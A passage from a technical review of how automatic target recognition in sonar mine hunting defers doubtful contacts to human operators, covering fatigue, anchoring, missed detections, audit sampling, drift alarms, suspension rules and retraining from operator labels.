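where $w(n)$ is the operator's accuracy after $n$ deferred cases, $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ are the highest and lowest levels, $n_0$ is the midpoint of the decline, and $k$ sets how steep it is. For a session of 100 cases, one of their example curves starts at 90 percent, peaks at 100 percent after five deferred cases, and falls to 85 percent at about the 38th and 73 percent at the 60th.

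In this model, each deferral makes the operator slightly less accurate on later cases. The system may therefore decide a moderately doubtful case itself to keep the operator fresh for a harder one. Zhang and colleagues train the deferral rule by trial and error on simulated sessions, with limits on how many cases it may defer. They report that it beat earlier methods at every level of coverage, but the human experts were simulated and recovered only between sessions, so breaks within a session had no effect.

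Mine hunting often allows a simpler remedy. When a vehicle delivers a whole survey at once, the software can first show the contacts where the operator's judgment is most valuable, while the operator is fresh. Sorting strictly by the classifier's score would bring back anchoring, because the operator could guess the classifier's answer from a contact's place in the list. The software can avoid this by dividing the contacts into two or three groups by importance and shuffling the contacts within each group.

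### From students to trained operators

These findings support a fairly simple display that tells the operator the classifier deferred the contact, shows roughly what share of deferred contacts are usually mines, and hides the classifier's answer until the operator has recorded their own. The evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others, mainly because most participants were novices.

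Anchoring is likely to affect professionals too. Bondi and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which incorrect advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Bondi's team also gave its own test to two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs. The deferral notice helped both, but the other effects differed somewhat from those in the main group, and two people are too few to show why.

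The low-prevalence effect has the best support among trained people, since it appears in both baggage and cancer screening. The only evidence for the test-taker's effect in deferred sets is a single study of people who had just learned the task. Trained operators have a much better idea of how common mines are, so this result is the least likely to apply to them.

Knocton and colleagues expect experienced sonar operators to recognise the ATR's errors more quickly than their participants did. Such operators might be less inclined to follow its setting, but might also lose trust in it sooner. Mines appeared in half of the experiment's images, far more often than on a real seabed. Even a repeat with trained operators would therefore be a poor guide to their miss rate at sea unless mines were also rare in the images.

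A single navy would struggle to settle these questions with its own staff. Bondi and colleagues collected nearly 4,000 judgments for each display, but ten operators judging 80 contacts each would provide only 200 per display. With so few, chance alone would often produce a difference larger than the 3.5 points that the deferral notice added.

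## Finding errors that never reach the operator

A good display helps only with the contacts the operator sees, and the system can fail to show the operator a mine in two ways. The detector may not mark the mine as a contact, so there is nothing to defer. Or the classifier may make a confident error, calling the mine clutter with a score on the automatic side of the threshold. Checking the classifier's decisions can uncover confident errors but not mines the detector missed, because the classifier never made a decision about them.

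### Objects that the detector does not mark

Many detectors work by detecting strong echoes. Moore and colleagues used one that picks out highly reflective patches of the image. A mine under a layer of mud may reflect too little sound to stand out. If so, it never reaches the classifier, and tests of the classifier do not count it as a miss.

A fault in the recording can hide even a large object. Aubard and colleagues describe a sidescan sonar image that a vehicle recorded at the surface in a storm. The sonar kept coming out of the water, which left black lines across the image, and the software failed to detect a wall.

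An operator who searched random patches of the raw image would rarely find an object the detector had overlooked. Suppose the detector overlooks 12 mines in one square kilometre. If the operator inspects 100 patches of 10 by 10 metres, which is 1 percent of the area, the chance of seeing at least one of those mines is about 11 percent.

### Mapping weak areas with simulated objects

Simulated objects reveal more about the detector, because the software can insert as many as it needs and record where it put them. Guerneve and colleagues use them to map an ATR's weak areas during the mission:

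1. The software estimates the height of the seabed at each point in the recorded sidescan image.
2. It places a three-dimensional computer model of the object at random positions and traces the paths of the sound to work out the highlight and shadow.
3. A generative adversarial network, a type of network that learns to produce realistic images, makes the inserted objects look like the output of that particular sonar.
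4. The ATR processes the altered image, and the software records which of the inserted objects it found.
5. The software repeats this with new positions and averages the results into a map of the detection rate at each location.
6. SeeByte's vehicle-control software, Neptune, compares the map with a limit set by the operator. At the end of the mission, it sends the vehicle back over the areas below that limit.

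The mapping takes between half a second and a minute for an image of 1,000 sonar pulses. Greater accuracy takes longer because it requires more insertions at each location. If the ATR finds 80 percent of objects at some location, a test with 10 objects there will typically be off by about 13 percentage points, and a test with 100 by about 4.

The map can also give a rough count of the mines the ATR has missed. If the ATR has found six mines in an area where it detects 60 percent of simulated mines, about four more probably remain. If it has found none, the map can't give a count, but a low detection rate means the area may still contain mines.

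Guerneve and colleagues demonstrated the map on a simulated mission over flat seabed and marine growth. The ATR did worse in the marine growth and at long range, where shadows cover more of the seabed. They left animals and acoustic artefacts to future work. Using missions with several passes, they also found that the map depends on the direction of travel, so a full assessment needs two passes at right angles. A vehicle that returns along its original line may therefore miss the same objects again.

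They do not report testing whether the ATR misses real mines where it misses simulated ones, or how many extra mines the return trips find. Simulated objects can differ from real ones in ways that affect a classifier. *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* (2019) describes earlier work in which a classifier trained on real sonar data reached almost 90 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for classifiers trained on synthetic data. That work used synthetic data for training, not testing, but the gap is a good reason to check the map against exercise mines on a real seabed. The map also covers only the shapes that the developer inserts, so it is of little use for predicting whether the ATR would miss an unfamiliar mine.

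The same simulation could help measure confident errors. The ATR assigns a type and a confidence to every contact, so the software could count the simulated mines that the ATR detects but would automatically dismiss as clutter.

### Confident errors in new conditions

Medical researchers call confident errors "silent failures". In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) identify differences between the training images and those the classifier is used on as a main source of failures. For sonar, Aubard and colleagues list differences in sonar brand, operating frequency and environment.

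Classifiers can become less accurate when they are used in a new location. Moore and colleagues trained each classifier on images from two locations and tested it on images from a third. All the classifiers were nearly perfect on their training images by the end of training, but their average precision at the new locations ranged from 55 to 90 out of 100. (Average precision is high when real targets get higher scores than clutter.) A developer who looked only at the training results would have expected almost no errors. About one in five test images showed a target. Targets are much rarer on a real seabed, so the same classifiers would raise more false alarms there for each target they found.

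A new sensor can have a similar effect. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) tested 160 classifiers for fetal ultrasound images and found that they were less accurate on images from other sites and scanners.

Unfamiliar objects need a different kind of check, and *Null Space Analysis for Detecting Unknown Objects During Automatic Target Recognition Tasks* (2024) describes one for sonar. Some combinations of the numbers entering a neural network layer have no effect on its output, and these combinations form the null space. The method adjusts the network so that familiar contacts have almost no component in the null space. A contact with a large component there is probably neither known clutter nor an expected target, and the system can flag it for review. Aubard and colleagues report that this method did better than two general-purpose alternatives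 on sonar images, but their 2024 survey found only four sonar papers on detecting unfamiliar inputs and two on measuring uncertainty.

### Whether the scores still rank errors correctly

Deferral can still work when conditions change if wrong decisions continue to get lower confidence than right ones. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary photographs and medical images, where the simplest confidence score, the highest class probability, has done surprisingly well. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) found it to be the best method overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores on six medical datasets and found that none of the advanced ones consistently beat it.

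Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 20 scores on five networks. They used 77 changes to the images, including blur and noise of increasing severity, drawings of the objects, and photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The table shows five of the scores on three of the networks. Each value is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

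| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Distance to similar training images | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Distance to class averages | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY (Shin and Kim's method) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The distance to class averages is useful on two of the networks and worse than guessing on the third. A developer therefore cannot assume that a novelty score that worked on someone else's classifier will work on their own. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) likewise found that the best score depends on the network and on how much the new images differ from the old ones.

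CANARY adds a measure of novelty to the highest class probability. It first removes the main patterns of variation from the network's features, because these mostly separate the classes and so repeat what the class probability already contains. It then measures how unusual the remainder is for the predicted class. The combined score is

$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$$

where $s_m$ is the contact's percentile for confidence among correctly classified validation images, $s_r$ is its percentile for typicality, and $w$ is a weight between 0.70 and 0.95 in the main tests. Suppose that $w$ is 0.9 and a contact has middling confidence, so $s_m$ is 0.5. If its remainder is more unusual than that of 99 percent of the validation images, $s_r$ is 0.01, and the contact gets the same score as one of middling typicality with an $s_m$ of 0.32. It is therefore more likely to reach the operator.

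This method matched or beat the highest class probability in 379 of 385 tests, but usually by very little. Shin and Kim also point out that it cannot catch an error when the changed image is typical of the wrong class. For example, if a half-buried mine looks exactly like a boulder, no score computed from that image alone would reveal the mistake.

Distance scores can do better at recognising unfamiliar inputs than at ranking errors. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) calls them more reliable than class probabilities for radar images of ships. But Bernhardt and colleagues caution that a method that is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs is not necessarily better at detecting errors on familiar ones. A mine-hunting system faces both problems at once, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers still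 mostly test them separately.

Recognising changed conditions from a single case can also be very hard. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) reports that classifier confidence scored 0.528 at this task in a test on time-series data, where 0.5 is guessing. A better measure scored 0.666, but catching 95 percent of the cases from changed conditions also meant flagging 72 percent of the familiar ones. An operator who received all the flagged cases would be reviewing nearly every case.

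A fixed threshold can become invalid even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a new seabed makes the classifier more confident about every contact without changing how it ranks them. In the thousand-contact example, the system might then defer 20 contacts instead of 100. If the other 80 are as difficult as before, the classifier makes about 36 errors on them, and its error rate on automatic decisions rises from 2.8 to about 6 percent.

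### When the average improves but a subgroup does worse

Confident errors can also concentrate in one kind of case while overall accuracy looks good. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies this on five datasets. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, including the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

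Jones and colleagues raised the confidence threshold step by step and measured the accuracy of the remaining automatic decisions. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. For the group with the lowest initial accuracy, accuracy fell steadily on a set of celebrity photographs, and results were mixed on three other datasets, including the X-rays. On pairs of sentences, that group's accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent when the classifier decided only half the cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77 to 95 percent.

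They explain this with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold removes the cases with margins near zero. If most of a group's margins are positive, this removes a larger share of the errors than of the right answers. If most are negative, it removes a larger share of the right answers.

In an invented example, 5 percent of contacts belong to a hard group, such as objects half buried in mud. The margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for ordinary contacts and −0.5 for the hard group. The system defers every contact whose confidence is below 1, where 0 means undecided.

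| | Ordinary contacts | Hard group | All contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without deferral | 93% | 31% | 90% |
| Share deferred | 30% | 62% | 32% |
| Accuracy of automatic decisions | 99% | 18% | 97% |
| Automatic errors per 100 contacts, before deferral | 7 | 69 | 10 |
| Automatic errors per 100 contacts, after deferral | 1 | 31 | 2 |

Deferral cuts the number of automatic errors in the hard group by more than half, even though accuracy on the group's remaining automatic decisions falls from 31 to 18 percent. The group therefore does better if the operator handles its deferred contacts well. But a developer who sees 97 percent accuracy may trust all the automatic decisions, including those on the hard group, most of which are wrong.

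Later work examines whose cases get deferred. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so deferral can widen existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about small subgroups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that predicts pupils' answers deferred 19 to 22 percent of cases for every gender group. The rate varied more by age, from 15 to 18 percent for younger pupils to 22 to 29 percent for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. Equal rates would require a separate threshold for each age group, which may not be sensible if the questions really are harder.

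Charusaie and Samadi prove that a fair classifier and a fair expert can form an unfair system, so testing the classifier and the operator separately is not enough. Suppose each finds half of the type A mines and half of the type B mines, but they find different halves of type A and the same half of type B. Ideal deferral then finds all the type A mines but only half of type B. Counting the combined system's errors separately for each type would reveal this, but *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that medical benchmarks do not yet test fairness and deferral together.

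Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training the classifier to minimise its error on the worst group instead of its average error. Deferral then improved accuracy on every group, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method needs group labels for the training images, so it can help with known types of mine and seabed but not with a group that nobody has identified.

### Inputs that someone has altered

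People can also cause confident errors on purpose. Small changes to an image can mislead a classifier, and Aubard and colleagues count four sonar papers on such attacks. Deferral is also vulnerable, because the deferral score usually comes from the same network. Altered inputs could make a wrong decision look certain, or make many harmless contacts look doubtful and fill the operator's queue.

The organisation that runs the system can misuse deferral too. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions may cite uncertainty as an excuse to defer people they would rather not serve.

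A random check is harder to evade, because the chance of selecting a case does not depend on its score.

### The arithmetic of an audit sample

An audit sample is a set of automatic decisions, drawn at random, that a person checks. If the error rate is $e$, the chance that a sample of $n$ independent decisions contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a sample of 100 contacts has a 9.5 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. At 10 seconds per contact, the operator needs about 17 minutes to check the smaller sample and more than eight hours to check the larger one.

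A small audit can detect large failures, but finding no errors in it is weak evidence that the error rate is low. In the thousand-contact example, the classifier makes 25 errors in 900 automatic decisions. A sample of 100 of those decisions has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error, but only a 38 percent chance of including any of the four missed mines.

The calculation also assumes that the operator recognises every error in the sample. An operator looking at the same image may make the same mistake as the classifier. If the operator recognises only half of the confident errors, it takes 6,000 checks instead of 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

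False alarms also complicate the audit. If a sample contains 3,000 contacts that the classifier called clutter, and three of them are mines, an operator who mistakes 5 percent of clutter for mines would report about 150 harmless objects along with those three. Someone then has to check each reported object with a camera, a diver or another sonar pass. Without that check, the audit mostly measures the operator's errors.

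Mixing audit contacts with deferred ones can also lead the operator to miss more mines, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rarer. In the example, 15 of the 100 deferred contacts are mines, and adding 100 contacts that the classifier called clutter would reduce the share of mines to about 8 percent. A separate audit session would leave the deferred set unchanged, but the operator would then know that the classifier had been confident about every contact in the audit.

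### Choosing where to audit

A stratified audit divides the automatic decisions into groups, such as by type of seabed, distance from the vehicle or level of confidence, and draws a random sample from each. The developer can then check more contacts from groups where errors seem likely or would do the most harm.

In the thousand-contact example, the classifier labels 848 contacts as clutter without referring them to the operator, and four of these are mines. Suppose that 150 of the 848 lie on rough ground and 698 on smooth ground. The table compares two ways of using the same 17 minutes.

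| Where the four missed mines are | Chance of including one in 100 drawn from all 848 | Chance with 75 from rough ground and 25 from smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Three on rough ground, one on smooth | 40% | 88% |
| All four on smooth ground | 40% | 14% |

Stratifying helps a lot if the developer guesses correctly where the errors are, but hurts if the guess is wrong. Every group therefore needs some checks, even the ones that look safe. A map made with simulated objects can improve the guess.

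The developer also has to weight the results when estimating the total number of errors. In this audit, the operator checks one in two contacts on rough ground but only one in 28 on smooth ground, so a missed mine found on rough ground counts as about two and one found on smooth ground counts as about 28. Because a single find on smooth ground can change the estimate a lot, the developer should not treat the estimate as precise.

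Each group also needs enough checks to support its own conclusion. Checking 100 contacts in each of five groups takes 83 minutes per survey. A navy can spread the checks over several surveys if conditions stay the same, but it will then notice a problem in any one group later. Audited contacts can also help with training if the developer allows for how they were selected.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm warns that new data differ from the data used to set the threshold. The share of deferred contacts, the average confidence, the average novelty score and the number of contacts per square kilometre can all serve as drift alarms without labels or the operator's time.

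A score too weak for judging a single contact can still reveal a change across a whole survey. In the time-series test, the better score reached 0.666. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, this means the changed conditions moved the average by about 0.6 standard deviations. The average of 100 independent contacts varies by 0.1 standard deviations, so the change would be six times the usual random variation. Over 900 contacts, even the change in confidence, which reached 0.528, would be three times the random variation. Real contacts are not independent, so the developer should again set the limits from past surveys instead of this formula.

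Some novelty scores move in the wrong direction. *CURE-OOD* (2026) found that standard scores could rate familiar patients as less familiar than new ones when the images were acquired differently. That system predicted survival times, and its outputs do not behave like class probabilities, so the result may not apply to mine classifiers. An alarm that responds to changes in the score in either direction is still safer.

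An alarm that doesn't use labels can also sound when the classifier is still accurate, or stay silent when it isn't. A change to darker images may set it off even if they are just as easy to classify. Five mines of an unfamiliar type among 1,000 contacts would hardly affect any average, so the alarm could miss them. If the alarm sounds by chance in one survey in 20 and each alarm leads to an audit of 100 contacts, these false alarms take the operator less than a minute per survey on average.

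Labels allow a more direct test. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) fits a curve that converts a classifier's stated confidence into observed frequencies. In its example, a classifier that separates vehicles from animals gave raw scores that were too close to 0 and 1. A change in the curve over time is a sign that the classifier has lost its calibration. In mine hunting, the labels would have to come from audits. Among 100 contacts with a stated confidence of 99 percent, a calibrated classifier makes one error on average, and one that is right only 97 percent of the time makes three. A single sample of that size is often too small to distinguish the two.

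A running total can combine several audits. After each survey, the software adds the number of errors the audit found and subtracts two, which is halfway between an acceptable count of one and a serious count of three. If the total falls below zero, the software resets it to zero. If the classifier starts making three errors per 100 decisions, the total rises by about one per survey and reaches four after roughly four surveys. By then the classifier has made about 3,600 automatic decisions, about 108 of them wrong.

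### When to suspend automatic decisions

An audit or alarm does little good unless someone has decided what should follow. A suspension rule settles this in advance. For example, the system could stop deciding contacts by itself if an audit of 100 decisions finds seven or more errors.

In the thousand-contact example, the classifier's usual error rate on automatic decisions is 2.8 percent, and at that rate this rule would suspend the classifier needlessly in about 2 percent of surveys. If a harder seabed raises the error rate to 12 percent, the rule would suspend it in about 96 percent of surveys. If the error rate rises only to 5 percent, the rule would suspend it in about 23 percent.

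After a suspension, the operator has to review the other 800 contacts, which takes about two hours and 13 minutes. Needless suspensions are rare, so they add only about three minutes per survey on average. The audit takes 17 minutes every time, so under normal conditions it uses more of the operator's time than needless suspensions do.

Missed mines need a stricter rule, but suspending the system after any confirmed miss may be impractical. With four missed mines among the 848 contacts called clutter, an audit of 100 of those contacts would include at least one missed mine in about 40 percent of ordinary surveys. If a navy considers even one such miss unacceptable, this classifier is not accurate enough to rule out contacts without human review, whatever the audit finds.

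A suspension can also cover only the conditions in which the errors occurred. If the audit finds the errors on rough ground, the operator can review the 150 contacts the classifier dismissed there in 25 minutes, while the classifier continues elsewhere. This is reasonable only if the audit also checked enough contacts on smooth ground.

The rule has to cover missions where nobody can take over. A vehicle out of contact can keep its images for later review and report the area as unfinished, or it can make another pass if it has enough battery. Before automatic decisions resume, the developer needs labelled contacts from the new conditions to set and check a new threshold. Even after 300 automatic decisions without an error, the developer can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 1 percent. Labelling 300 contacts takes the operator 50 minutes, so restarting the system safely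 can take much longer than a single audit.

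## Using the operator's labels to improve the classifier

A developer can also use each contact that the operator labels to train the classifier, so that it decides similar contacts correctly by itself on later surveys. Bedrock, the survey company whose analysts check contacts while the vehicles are still at sea, does this continuously, according to its press release in Seapower Magazine. But a label goes through several steps before it changes an automatic decision, and a mistake at any of them can make the classifier worse.

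### From a label to a changed decision

Suppose the operator recognises a deferred contact as a concrete mooring block and labels it clutter. The software records the label together with the sonar image, the range, the type of seabed, the classifier's version and score, and whether the operator had seen the classifier's answer. Without that last item, a developer can't later separate the operator's own judgments from those the classifier influenced.

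The record should also separate what an object is from whether it matters to the client. Bedrock's analysts judge each detection by what the client needs to know. An analyst might reject a lost fishing trap in a search for unexploded bombs but accept the same trap in a survey of debris. A classifier trained on both answers gets contradictory labels for identical images.

Someone then has to verify the label with a camera, a diver or another sonar pass. Checking every label takes too long, so they might check only the contacts that the operator called mines, which need a closer look anyway. In the thousand-contact example, the operator would call 23 of the 100 deferred contacts mines, and 10 of the 23 would be clutter. Checking all 23 would correct those 10 labels but miss the two mines that the operator called clutter. The classifier would then train on 13 mines labelled correctly and two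 labelled as clutter.

The developer uses some of the verified contacts for training and the rest for testing. All images of one object have to go into the same set. A classifier trained on one view of a mooring block will probably recognise another, so a test on the second view would overstate its accuracy on new objects.

After the update, the developer has to recheck the deferral threshold, as after any change to the classifier. Before releasing the new version, the developer should also run both versions on the same test contacts and look at the decisions that changed. If the new version corrects 30 false alarms but misses 10 mines that the old one found, it makes 20 fewer errors, yet it is far worse if a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. Vehicles should carry the old version too, in case the new one does badly at sea. The operators also need to know about the release.

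### Case memory and retraining

A developer can add a new label to a memory of labelled cases or use it to retrain the network's weights. A system with a case memory, such as the external-memory network of Sledge and colleagues, compares a new contact's features with those of the labelled cases. ISTI's product listing *Adaptive Target Recognition System* describes another sonar system that matches images to learned ones and learns from operators' feedback in the field, but gives no test results.

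Suppose the system classifies each object by a majority vote among the five most similar stored cases. For a mooring block, three of these are mines and two are clutter, so the system calls it a mine. The operator corrects the label to clutter, and the software stores the case. When the vehicle passes an almost identical block, the stored case is the closest match and displaces the fifth, which was a mine, so the vote is now three to two for clutter. One label has changed the decision immediately, and deleting the stored case would change it back.

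Retraining adjusts weights that the network uses for every contact. One block among several thousand training images barely changes those weights, so the developer usually collects more examples first. The network may then learn a pattern that also covers blocks seen from other ranges and angles, whose features might not resemble those of the stored block. But retraining can also change decisions on contacts unrelated to mooring blocks, so it needs much wider testing.

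A wrong label does more immediate damage in a case memory than in retraining, where one wrong label among thousands has little effect. If the "block" was really a mine, the system may misclassify the next mine of that type. The developer can reduce this danger by letting a new "mine" label take effect immediately, because at worst it causes false alarms, and holding back a new "clutter" label until a camera or diver has confirmed it. Until then, the system keeps deferring similar contacts.

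A navy can use a case memory during the mission and retrain the network on the same cases afterwards. But retraining changes the features, so the software then has to recompute them for every stored case, which it can do only if it has kept the images.

### Active learning in sonar

In active learning, the program chooses which cases a person should label. This suits searches for mines and unexploded bombs because labels are expensive to get. *Detection of buried targets* (Zhang, Liao and Carin, 2004) applied the method to a real site with buried ordnance. The program selected some of the buried objects for labelling and used the labels to build a classifier for the others. Dura and colleagues (2005) used active learning for mine-like objects in sidescan sonar images.

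Later work dealt with contacts that arrive one after another and may belong to no known class. *Online Active Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (Kriminger, Cobb and Principe, 2015) describes a classifier that can send difficult contacts to an outlier bin, from which the system can build models of new types of object. The system also tracks several hypotheses about its decisions at once, and more when it is less certain. On simulated sidescan data, it beat standard active learning methods and identified new objects much more accurately than clustering alone. The system was meant to label new objects automatically, so sending a contact to the outlier bin is not quite deferral, although an operator could also look through the bin.

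Most of the new labels in any realistic survey are clutter. *Online learning with minority class resampling* (Pekala and Llorens) considers detection problems in which non-targets outnumber targets by at least 100 to 1 and the background slowly changes. At 100 to 1, a batch of ten new labels contains no target about 90 percent of the time. A classifier trained only on the newest batch would usually be trained on clutter alone, so the developer has to keep reusing the few stored targets. Those few also have to represent targets that vary widely. *Long-term learning for adaptive underwater UXO classification* (Hall, 2022) lists shape, composition, orientation and burial among the differences between targets that make classification hard.

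### Retraining during a simulated mission

The SeeByte study by de Bodinat and colleagues tested retraining during a mission. They simulated sidescan images under 160 conditions, which combined various seabeds with eight levels of sensor noise. Each condition had 500 images, each covering 50 by 25 metres of seabed. One image in five contained a cone, a cylinder or a wedge. They first trained the ATR on 49 of the easier conditions, mostly flat or gently rippled seabed, which resembled the small amount of real data the company had.

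Each test mission had 100 images. The operator labelled all of them, and the ATR retrained after every ten. A full update used ten images from the mission and ten from the original training set. De Bodinat and colleagues compared several ways of choosing both sets of ten.

For the mission images, the simplest choice was the latest ten. Another was hard mining, which favours images on which the ATR did badly. It picks image $i$ with probability

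$$p_i=\frac{L_i+\varepsilon\bar L}{\sum_j\left(L_j+\varepsilon\bar L\right)}$$

where $L_i$ is the ATR's most recent loss on that image, $\bar L$ is the average loss and $\varepsilon$ controls how often easy images get a turn. If there are two images with losses of 0.1 and 0.9, an $\varepsilon$ of 0 picks the harder one 90 percent of the time, and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 picks it 70 percent of the time.

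The software could also pick the images most similar to the newest one. It cuts each image into small patches, uses a network to reduce them to texture features and records how often each feature value occurs. It then calculates the earth mover's distance between two images, which is the least shifting needed to turn one image's distribution of feature values into the other's. Images of rippled sand are therefore close to each other and far from images of rock, whatever objects lie on the sand.

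The table shows the change in mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over object types and measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Images from the original training set | Images from the mission | Missions with one condition (start: 81.3) | Missions with several conditions (start: 80.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Latest ten | +2.2 | −4.0 |
| None | Hard | +5.5 | +0.4 |
| None | Similar | +3.6 | +1.1 |
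| Random | Latest ten | +5.3 | +3.6 |
| Random | Hard | +6.3 | +4.3 |
| Random | Similar | +5.8 | +4.8 |
| Similar | Latest ten | +6.9 | +3.8 |
| Similar | Hard | +7.1 | +4.9 |
| Similar | Similar | +6.1 | +5.3 |

The drop of 4.0 points is an example of forgetting. A network uses the same weights for every seabed, and an update changes them to reduce the loss on the images in the batch. If the batch contains only rippled sand, the calculation doesn't penalise a change that improves decisions on sand but worsens them on rock. When the vehicle reaches rock, the ATR does worse there than it would have at launch. On missions with a single condition, the next images resemble the last ones, so worse decisions on other seabeds don't affect the score.

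Including older images in an update reduces forgetting because changes that worsen decisions on those images raise the loss. Including some older images matters more than which ones are chosen. On missions with several conditions, the average change was −0.8 points with no older images, +4.2 with random ones and +4.7 with similar ones. Some of this gain may come just from using more images, since an update without older images seems to have used ten images instead of twenty.

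The loss of 4.0 points in De Bodinat and colleagues' results is a clear exception to their conclusion that retraining during the mission consistently improves on a fixed classifier. A developer who left out the older images to save memory on the vehicle could end up with an ATR that worsens as the operator labels more.

The simulation makes retraining look easier than it would be at sea. It treats the operator's labels as correct and has the operator label every image, whereas deferral yields labels only for an unrepresentative selection of contacts. One simulated image in five contains an object, so only about one batch in nine has none. On a real seabed, far more batches would contain no objects. The vehicle also needs an operator who can see its images while it is still surveying.

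De Bodinat and colleagues measured the ATR's accuracy only on the current mission, though they accept some loss of generality in exchange for better results there. An ATR that has gained 7.1 points over one seabed may have become worse on others, so it is safer to begin the next mission from the original weights.

Frequent updates also leave too little new data between them to recheck the threshold properly. A mission of 100 images has about ten updates, and each batch of ten images contains about two objects, far too few to set a threshold. The vehicle could recompute the threshold on stored test images after every update, but those images would come from earlier seabeds rather than the one the ATR is adapting to. Even if an update raises average precision, that doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still defers the right contacts.

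### Contacts to decide and contacts to learn from

A case needs a human decision if the operator can probably prevent a serious error on it. These cases are often different from the ones that are useful for training the classifier, whose labels will improve many later decisions.

In the earlier cost example, a miss costs 100, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.2, and the operator misses one mine in ten. Suppose the classifier gives a single object lying against a wreck in a ferry lane a 1 percent chance of being a mine. Deferring it lowers the expected cost from 0.99 to 0.35, so it should go to the operator. But the label will hardly ever be useful again if nothing else in the area looks like that object.

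Three hundred nearly identical mooring blocks lie outside the harbour. The classifier gives each a 90 percent chance of being a mine and labels it as one. The cost rule doesn't send contacts with such a high probability to the operator, but adding a camera picture of one block to the training data could prevent up to 299 false alarms. Preventing all 299 would save more than 450 times as much as deferring the object by the wreck, before subtracting the cost of the camera trip and of checking enough other blocks to be confident that no mine lies among them.

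A common shortcut in active learning is to have the operator label the contacts with scores closest to 50 percent, but this can waste the operator's time. Some images are so blurred that mines and rocks look identical, and the classifier's scores for such images will stay near 50 percent however many it trains on. A second pass over one of these contacts would help identify it, but labeling it would not help the classifier with the next blurred image.

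A developer can therefore divide the operator's time between contacts. If the operator has time for 100, the developer might choose the 90 with the largest expected saving and 10 more that would help improve the classifier. Those 10 can wait until after the mission, when a second operator or a camera picture may be available.

### How fast requests for labels can fall

If each label from the operator also settles later cases, the system should need the operator less over time. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) works out how quickly the number of requests can fall. The system it studies starts with no labelled cases, and every error counts from the beginning. By contrast, research on learning to defer usually starts from a finished dataset, and research on active learning usually ignores errors the system makes while learning.

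Cases arrive one at a time, each described by $d$ numbers. The system can ask an expert, who always gives the right label, or guess. Asking earns a reward of $\alpha$, which is zero or negative. A correct guess earns $\beta$ and a wrong one earns $\gamma$, which is no better than $\alpha$, but the system never finds out which it was. Regret after $T$ cases is the shortfall from a system that always guesses right:

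$$R(T)=\beta T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[r_t]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for case $t$. In the experiments, $\beta$ was 1, $\alpha$ was −1 and $\gamma$ was −10, so each request added 2 to the regret and each wrong guess added 11.

The main algorithm classifies a case itself only when the earlier labels leave no doubt. Suppose shadow length alone separated clutter from mines, with all clutter below 1 metre and all mines above. Once the operator has labelled shadows of 0.3 and 0.8 metres as clutter, a shadow of 0.5 metres must be clutter, and the algorithm labels it without asking the operator. A shadow of 0.9 metres lies outside the known range of either class, so it goes to the operator, whose label extends the clutter range to 0.9 metres.

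Requests then quickly become less frequent. After $n$ pieces of clutter, the next one lies outside the known range only if its shadow is the shortest or the longest so far. The chance is $2/(n+1)$, or 2 percent after 99 pieces. Adding up these chances gives the guarantee that, with one measurement and $N$ classes, the system makes on average at most $2N\ln(T+1)$ requests in $T$ cases. With two classes, that is about 28 requests in 1,000 cases, 37 in 10,000 and 55 in a million. Réveillard and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this worst-case growth by more than a constant factor.

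When each case has $d$ measurements, the known range of a class becomes a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all its labelled points. The system guesses the label of a case that falls inside a hull and asks the operator about any other case. The bound on regret grows like $(\log T)^d$, which is still slow compared with $T$ if $d$ is small.

The guarantee is of little use for realistic values of $d$, because the number of labels needed to cover a substantial part of a class grows exponentially with $d$. The theory becomes informative once $T$ exceeds roughly $e^d$, which is about 485 million cases for 20 measurements. In the experiments, each case was described by between 784 and 4,096 numbers. A system that classified cases itself only when it was certain would ask the expert about almost all of them.

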